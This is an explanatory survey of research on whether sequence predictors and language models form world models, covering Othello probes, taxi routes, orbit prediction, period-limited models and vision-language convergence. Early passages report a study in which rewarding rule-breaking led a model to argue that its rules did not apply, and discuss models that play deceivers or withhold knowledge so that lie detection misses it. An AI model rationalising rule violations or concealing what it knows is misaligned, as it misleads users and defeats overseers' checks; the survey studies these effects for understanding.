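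*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes one way models might become less like characters. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer does not train the reasoning before it to stay close to human language, so the reasoning can drift in style and even in what its words mean. If it no longer reads like anything a person would think, asking what the Assistant is thinking becomes less useful. Reinforcement learning can also change the character directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that rewarding a model for breaking its rules overrode much of its trained character, and that its reasoning then often contained arguments that the rules did not apply. Making excuses is quite a human way to misbehave, so a model can lose its good character and still resemble a person.

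### Shaping the persona during pretraining

If post-training can only choose from the characters that pretraining provides, developers might do better to include the character they want in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They inserted a short comment into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Another model wrote the comments in the first person, as an assistant judging the text by a written set of values. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

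The researchers trained several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only near the end, and a third without them. All had the same post-training. The researchers gave the models moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version. With a smaller model and a fifth of the training text, the gap was about 4 points. Early exposure gave no advantage in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

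The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies expressed the same persona, so the persona also had to become attached to the Assistant. To test whether values could carry over from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, which shows that what the persona said during pretraining carried over to the Assistant. The model without the comments never cited them, as expected, since it had never encountered them.

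Minder and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". They used one fairly short stage of supervised fine-tuning on small models, and measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed options rather than by what the models did. They also left open whether the persona would survive reinforcement learning.

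### Knowing something and being willing to write it

If a model writes what the inferred author would write, its answers can be worse than its knowledge. Its probability for an answer is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{author}} p(\text{author} \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{author}, \text{context})$$

Suppose experts answer a question correctly 95% of the time and cranks 10% of the time. If the context makes it 90% likely that the author is an expert and 10% likely that the author is a crank, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.87. If those likelihoods are reversed, the probability falls to about 0.19. The model has learned the same facts in both cases. Similarly, a base model may be able to write excellent code but often produce mediocre code, because mediocre code is more probable given the context.

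Andreas discusses a real example from TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that people often answer wrongly. A model gave truthful answers to about 38% of the questions with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and less than 20% with a prompt that contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. So for at least 38% of the questions, the model gave a truthful answer with the Professor Smith prompt and a false one with the conspiracy prompt. The test also counts refusals to commit as truthful, so this gap may overstate how often the model had the relevant knowledge but answered falsely. With the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of the answers were still false, so attributing answers to a better author does not supply facts the model lacks.

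Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If a model is making something up, asking again will produce very different answers. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep giving the same answer. For example, a model trained before the end of 2022 might keep saying that France holds the football World Cup. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester can expose this deception by playing each buyer in a separate conversation and comparing the answers.

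Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a search for signs of lying could miss information that a model is withholding. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model still contains the information, but the search could find nothing because Bob really doesn't know it and so isn't lying.

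## Do sequence predictors form coherent models of the world?

A model can contain information that its answers don't reveal, and it can give right answers for shallow reasons. To tell these cases apart, researchers train small networks on records of simple systems such as board games. They know the true state of the game after every move, so they can compare it with what the network has learned.

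If the compression view is right, a network trained on lists of moves will represent the board and use that representation. The philosophical critics can accept the result whether or not it does. Sutton's argument about imitation suggests that a network will do well in situations the players it imitates got into and badly in others. The author-and-character view has little bearing on boards, but it suggests that a network trained on expert games will learn about the experts as well as the rules.

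### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, so a move can change the colour of discs placed much earlier. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on game transcripts. Each transcript is a list of up to 60 tokens, each standing for the square where a player placed a disc. The researchers did not tell the network that there was a board, or that the tokens for C4 and C5 were related.

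Li and colleagues trained one version of their Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the second's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

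The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe takes the network's internal activations partway through a game and classifies each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares on the version trained on random games, compared with about 26% for probes of the same kind on an untrained network.

The untrained network does better than one might expect because its activations carry some information about the moves, which determine the board. A powerful probe can itself compute part of the board from that information. A probe can also find information that is in a network but has no effect on its output.

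Interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether the information affects the output. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board, for example with one white disc turned black, and then let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. If it made no use of this representation, it would have kept predicting moves for the original one. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, it averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the same altered boards. On boards that no legal game could produce, where memorised sequences would be no help, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

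Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, but these got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than this result suggested. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right, and adding a single vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc. So a failed probe is weak evidence too, because the experimenter may have looked for the right information under the wrong description. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board from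 them with up to 99% accuracy.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

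### Places and dates in a model trained on text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something similar in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They gave the base models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location across the world and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in historical figures' dates of death.

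A probe could predict locations well even if the model had no map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where France is during its own training, put every French town in the middle of France, and get most of the world roughly right. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. Leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. When a borough of New York was left out, the error was 0.43, not much better than guessing. The model evidently represents some geography beyond country names, though Gurnee and Tegmark call this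 evidence weak.

They also found single neurons whose activity tracks time. In the smallest model, they held one of these neurons at different values while giving the model the name and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19". This changed which decade the model predicted, so the model uses at least some of this information.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a map of this kind is only one part of a world model. A model could place Lyon correctly without being able to predict how closing a motorway would affect traffic there.

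### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real Manhattan taxi rides. Each route gives an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, north". The true world is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, which the networks were not given.

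Counting legal next turns is a poor test of whether a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. They therefore use a stricter definition. A network $m$ has recovered a world $W$ if, after any sequence $s$ that leads to a state $q$, it allows exactly the continuations that are legal from $q$:

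$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

Here $L$ stands for a set of continuations of any length, and in practice a network "allows" a turn if it assigns that turn a probability above 1%. One test based on this definition compares two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The valid continuations are the same, so the network should allow the same ones after both routes. The score on this test appears in the table as "compression", and a network that had learned the map would score 1.

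| Routes in the training data | Legal next turns | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe identified the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time. But the network almost never treated two routes to the same place as equivalent.

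The detour columns show how this affects navigation. At each turn, with some probability, the experimenters replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to find another route. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance per turn, about a third of trips would include a detour. The network failed on 31% of trips, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. Imitation learning is prone to compounding errors like this, and the result supports Sutton's worry about what happens when an imitator leaves its teacher's path.

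Vafa and colleagues also took the best of the three networks, the one trained on random walks, and drew the street map implied by its routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to routes from the real map at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

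The random-walk network still coped with detours far better than the others, and Othello shows the same pattern. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on these tests, while the championship version did badly and failed as soon as someone forced an unexpected move on it. Good players and good drivers avoid most of the situations they could get into, so records of their games and trips contain little about those situations. Li and colleagues had also noticed that the championship network's predictions depended on many squares that have no bearing on whether a move is legal, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose moves.

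### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing why they had that shape. Isaac Newton later explained them with laws that also apply to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton. Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at what a network assumes when it has to learn something new from very few examples. For Othello it works like this:

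1. Choose the state that the network might have learned to track, in this case the board.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on that state, by assigning each board a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task, then have it label other games.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks, and compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of games.

A network that thinks in terms of boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. It should not keep giving the same label to games that reach different ones. If $\phi(x)$ is the board that game $x$ reaches and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label from the copy trained on task $D$, the two measures are

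$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

with both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without any training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning the game had not helped at all. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. It had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next token and let the rest go.

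In a more favourable result from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to report which colour had more discs on the board. The network that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on moves had therefore taught it something reusable about boards, even though it didn't rely on the board when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

For the physics test, they simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

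$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To see what law the network was following, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance altogether. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple predictor, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

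That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so the network had practically no way to work out a planet's mass from its path. To deal with this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values for each test system. In a separate test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

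A deeper problem is that Kepler's ellipses predict these orbits as well as Newton's law does, so nothing in the training data favored learning the law. As with the tide tables, accurate predictions were possible without finding the cause. A network might still find the law if its data also included comets, tides and falling objects.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version on three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and a number for 10 of them, and had to predict the other numbers. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law, but they didn't recognise that it applied.

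### Why a network learns part of a board

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. At any point in an Othello game, the colour of some discs doesn't affect which moves are legal. A network can predict the next token perfectly without representing those discs, so it is odd that it represents them.

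Rofin and colleagues identify three ways in which training can strengthen a representation. The most direct is when the representation improves the prediction of the next token. It can also help predict later tokens, because the network can reuse what it computed earlier, which they call pre-caching. Finally, the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions will also happen at others where it isn't.

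Rofin and colleagues trained a network on Othello twice, identically, and on the second run measured how much each of the three contributed at every step. For discs that didn't affect the legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. Probes could therefore recover these discs, though less accurately than discs that did affect the legal moves. This explains both the board that Li and colleagues found and the confusion between boards with the same legal moves.

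Pre-caching also matters for ordinary text. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny language models on children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of them, which raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes identified parts of speech about as well in those models as in the others, so simple grammar doesn't seem to depend on pre-caching.

If later tokens help a network learn the state, training it to predict several tokens at once might help more. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Manhattan routes in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* and found small gains. On compression, where a perfect score is 1, an ordinary next-token network scored 0.108 and one that predicted eight tokens ahead scored 0.114. Adding a penalty that tied its forecasts to the states it would pass through raised the score to 0.143. The share of valid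 routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Suppose one route goes from A through C to E and another goes from B through D to E. Zhong and colleagues showed in a minimal model that training on the shared destination also strengthens the link from A to D, even though no road connects them.

### From small networks to large language models

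The Othello interventions show that next-token prediction can produce a representation of a hidden state that the network then uses, so in principle it can do the same in large models. But a large model, like a small one, could predict well and pass a probe yet still represent the system incoherently.

The failure rates can't be applied to language models because they depend so much on the training data. Internet text resembles the championship games in that people write for a purpose and leave out most of what could happen. For example, few people have described putting a kettle in a washing machine. But many people, including surveyors, tourists and novelists, write about the same city for different reasons, so a single account of the city helps to predict what they all write. Text also contains street directories and physics textbooks, whereas the taxi networks had to infer every street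 from lists of turns. However, text leaves most of the world unstated and its authors contradict one another, while a list of moves determines the board exactly.

The earlier paper by Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about what could follow, and it scored 0.21 on compression. A current reasoning model would probably do much better because it could list all six possible seatings before answering, but it would be working out the state in writing rather than already representing it internally. Later sections cover further evidence about large models, from comparisons with vision models and from their use as simulators for agents.

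### Training only on text from before a discovery

Today's models are trained on the work of Newton and Einstein, so we can't tell from their skill at physics whether they could have found the laws themselves. One way to test this is to train a model only on text written before a discovery. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law, so the text would contain some of the clues but not the finished theory.

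Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would not work, because the model would have to suppress what it knows. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained from scratch on text from before 1918, and notes that such a model has "no posterior knowledge to suppress". *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model built to study the same kind of cut-off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, the English model closest to Hassabis's date. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from scanned books. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 110 times as large. To make up for the shortage, Luo and colleagues trained on their text 2.6 times over. TypewriterLM got 43% right on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from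 2019, got 51%, and a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters got 77%. Some of the gap may come from the modern wording of the questions, but a model at this level is far from being able to derive general relativity.

Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly named the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues tried to filter out the catalogue notes and other material that modern libraries add to old books. The usual post-training methods would bring in modern knowledge too, so they taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions using answers taken from old documents. Claude Opus, a present-day model, wrote the first thousand questions to go with these answers, and people checked the questions for anachronisms.

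To check whether the cut-off had held, the researchers measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the centuries. This is encouraging, though modern words in the descriptions could account for some of the drop.

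These tests covered general ability and the cut-off, not discovery. We would learn little if TypewriterLM failed to derive general relativity, because the model is small and its training text contains little physics. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of that text, and Einstein was publishing in German. If a system succeeded but had also been trained with reinforcement learning, it would be hard to attribute the success to text prediction. A fair test would need far more text, in several languages, and even one footnote about the 1919 eclipse observations that supported the theory could invalidate it.

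## What text conveys about sight, sound and touch

A list of Othello moves is enough to work out the colour of every disc on the board, but no written description fully specifies what a kitchen looks like. Someone who writes about Anna's blue kettle leaves out the dent in its lid, the hum of the fridge and nearly everything else in the room. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for neural networks that process images, thinks training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

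### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text on the internet with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives both halves of the calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and storing a token takes about three bytes. With the higher figure, that makes

$$30 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

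A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports LeCun's figures for the eyes: about a million nerve fibres each, with every fibre carrying about one byte a second. For two eyes, that makes

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Before starting school, a child takes in about as much data by sight as a language model gets from its training text. LeCun repeated this comparison in Paris in July 2026, putting both amounts at roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

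The figure for vision holds up. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pig retinas that scale up to about 10 million bits a second for a human eye, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two. Bytes are a doubtful measure of how much there is to learn, though, because a child sees much the same kitchen every morning, while the text comes from millions of people with different kitchens. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is still full of information about how the world works. That is reasonable, since children repeatedly see dropped things fall. But the argument then depends on the kind of data a learner gets, and the byte count adds little to it.

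Blind children are a further problem for the byte count. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun extends the comparison to them, with touch in place of sight. Xie and Alanwar put touch at about a million bits a second, based on a 1980s estimate that is still the only one for the whole sense. Over 16,000 hours this comes to about $7 \times 10^{12}$ bytes, less than a tenth of the text in LeCun's calculation. Blind children still learn how objects behave. So if text-trained models lack something that children have, it is probably not the amount of data. They could be missing a kind of data that text doesn't contain, or the chance to pick things up and drop them, which is closer to Sutton's complaint.

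LeCun also supports his argument with what AI systems can't do. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he calls language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and in Paris he pointed to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. His company, AMI Labs, trains models on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because nobody could predict each droplet from a dropped bottle. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes an October study by Randall Balestriero and LeCun in which a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The result also suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

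### People born blind

People blind from birth know a great deal about how things look. Xie and Alanwar report that these people's knowledge of animals' appearance agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, describe a 2019 study by Kim and colleagues in which blind participants found it much harder than sighted participants did to group and sort animals by colour.

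Inference may explain part of this pattern. Someone who learns that a heron is a bird can work out that it has wings, feathers and a beak, but not that it is grey, so a blind person depends on somebody mentioning the colour.

Yang and colleagues point out that blind people learn about the world through touch and hearing as well as language. A blind person may have stroked a cat and felt how large a horse is. The other senses help least with colour, so the way blind people learn about colour is the closest human parallel to how a model learns from text.

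Xie and Alanwar distinguish the relations among concepts, which text contains, from the concepts' perceived content, which it doesn't. A person can know that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue without knowing what scarlet looks like. Knowing these relations also differs from perceiving a particular scene. Someone who knows perfectly how colours relate still has to look at Anna's kettle, or ask, to learn what colour it is.

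### Colour words and sensory ratings

Language models learn relations between colours from text. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the geometry of colour words in text-trained models resembled the geometry of the colours in human perception. Text contains some evidence of these relations, since people describe things as reddish orange but hardly ever as reddish green.

To study the senses in general, researchers compare models with people's ratings of words. In the largest set of ratings, the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly 39,707 English words relate to six kinds of perception, including sensations inside the body such as hunger, and to actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues used these and other norms in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to a summary in *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou,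 2026), the models' ratings agreed strongly with people's on properties that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. One would expect this if text conveys emotional and social associations better than bodily ones.

Text still conveys a good deal about the senses. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict the Lancaster ratings from word vectors that older models had learned from text. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, guessing the average rating every time gave a mean squared error of 0.028. The network's error was 0.016, about 43% lower.

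Its errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures taste and smell well. But most words have little to do with taste, so a predictor can achieve a small error by giving nearly every word a low taste rating. A fairer comparison would divide the error for each sense by how much that sense's ratings vary.

Gupta and colleagues also had the network rate invented words, and asked 281 students which of the words suggested each sense. The network rated "crilollering", for example, as strongly related to hearing. Its ratings correlated with the students' choices for six of the 11 dimensions, most strongly for bodily sensations (0.73) and hearing (0.69). The spelling of English words evidently contains some information about the senses.

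Results depend heavily on how researchers question the models. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, feelings, social matters and word associations, then compared the mix for each noun with the mix in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. They mentioned sensory and motor experience about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

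The same models did much better when asked to rate words on named scales, such as colour or touch. The best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models scored higher. So the models had learned much of what people associate with these words, but didn't use it the way people do when answering freely. Different prompts, instruction tuning and multimodal training did not close the gap.

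Yang and colleagues compared four language models with versions that the models' developers had extended to take images. They tested them on 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. The versions with vision scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69.04% right, compared with 86.00% for people.

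Most models did worst on the visual questions. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, got 38.25% of them right and 71.38% of the others, while people did about equally well on both. But many of the visual questions involve mentally turning or folding a shape, so low scores could reflect poor spatial reasoning as well as missing visual knowledge. The four pairs also date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers added vision to models that had already learned from text. The small gain shows that adding images this way taught the models little about the senses, but not what they would learn from images in other ways.

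A second test by Yang and colleagues suggests that images can help models represent visual words. It checked whether a model represents a word like "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score, 72.21%. On visual words, however, it scored 70.44%, while CLIP, which learned from the start by matching pictures with captions, scored 75.37%.

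### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models get larger and better, their internal representations converge on the same picture of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and images are shadows of the same world. If the hypothesis is right, a good enough language model will represent the world much as a vision model does.

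To test this, researchers need a way to compare two models whose internal numbers have no common meaning. They usually compare which things each model treats as similar:

1. Take $n$ pictures, each with a caption.
2. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record a vector for each item in each model.
3. For every item, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other items with the most similar vectors.
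4. Work out what share of the neighbours is the same in both models, and average this over all items.

With $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ for the neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and compared 10 neighbours for each. They found that stronger language models scored higher. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and the language model OpenLlama. The score was 0.135, which means that on average 1.35 of the 10 neighbours matched. For two unrelated models, about 0.1 of the 10 would match by chance.

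Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in each vector. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once, unrelated models score higher by chance as width grows relative to the number of items. The other reason is depth, the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models produce 144 scores and two 48-layer models produce 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

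Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputing the scores many times, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence found by measures of the whole arrangement disappeared. The remaining agreement was about which items are neighbours, not how far apart they are. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, and named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

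### How fine the agreement is

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may both match a photo of a car to the same few vehicles because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the models find different neighbours, both sensible. The vision model finds another car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

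When Koepke and colleagues increased the set from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score between language and vision models for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some fall was likely, because picking the same 10 items out of 15 million is much harder. But two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large sets. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set, the score between language and vision models remained stable as the set grew. The two kinds of model thus agree about broad categories but not about the details within them.

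Better captions only partly narrowed the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. With these captions, it reached 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, and 83 to 92% on one that mainly reflects the broad layout. Language models also agreed closely with one another about the details, so the details are not noise, but models that learned from text organise them differently from models that learned from images.

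Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is that representations agree completely, while overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest kinds of agreement.

Koepke and colleagues also found, in tests of 55 language models, that the trend had stalled. Models stronger than those Huh and colleagues had used no longer became more similar to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) traces this to the captions, based on a comparison of 21 language models on several sets of pictures. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its alignment with a vision model was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with the detailed captions people wrote for the DOCCI dataset. Shortening the DOCCI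 captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so the difference seems to come from how well a caption describes the picture, not from its length.

This is good evidence against the claim that the trend has stalled, but not against the claim that the agreement is coarse, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and 10 neighbours. Even under these favourable conditions, the agreement score between language and vision models was just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. The trend also held for a science test but not for school mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like.

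### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, another paper from November, asked whether what one model has learned about a word can change what another model does. They worked out, for each word, the direction in which to push a model's internal state to make the model more likely to produce that word. In symbols, the direction for word $t$ is

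$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and $J$ describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the final state, averaged over many texts.

They then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's word directions into another's. A rotation can't stretch or shrink anything, so it can work well only if the angles between words are already similar in both models, like two maps of the same town with north pointing different ways. They fitted the rotation on one set of words and tested it on others. Between language models, the rotation transferred 92% as much of the effect as the best mapping that could also stretch.

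Murphy and Brostow also took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text. When they added it to the part of Qwen3-VL's state that represented a photo of a dog, the model answered that the photo showed an elephant. Across many such pairs, when they altered only one half of a picture, the model named the new object in that half 92% of the time. However, Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, so part of the agreement between the two models could come from that training.

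They therefore repeated the test with 19 vision models trained only to sort photos into 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. A rotated direction from a language model made the right category about 20 times more likely relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was only 23% as strong as that of the vision model's own direction. From vision to language, the figure was 20%.

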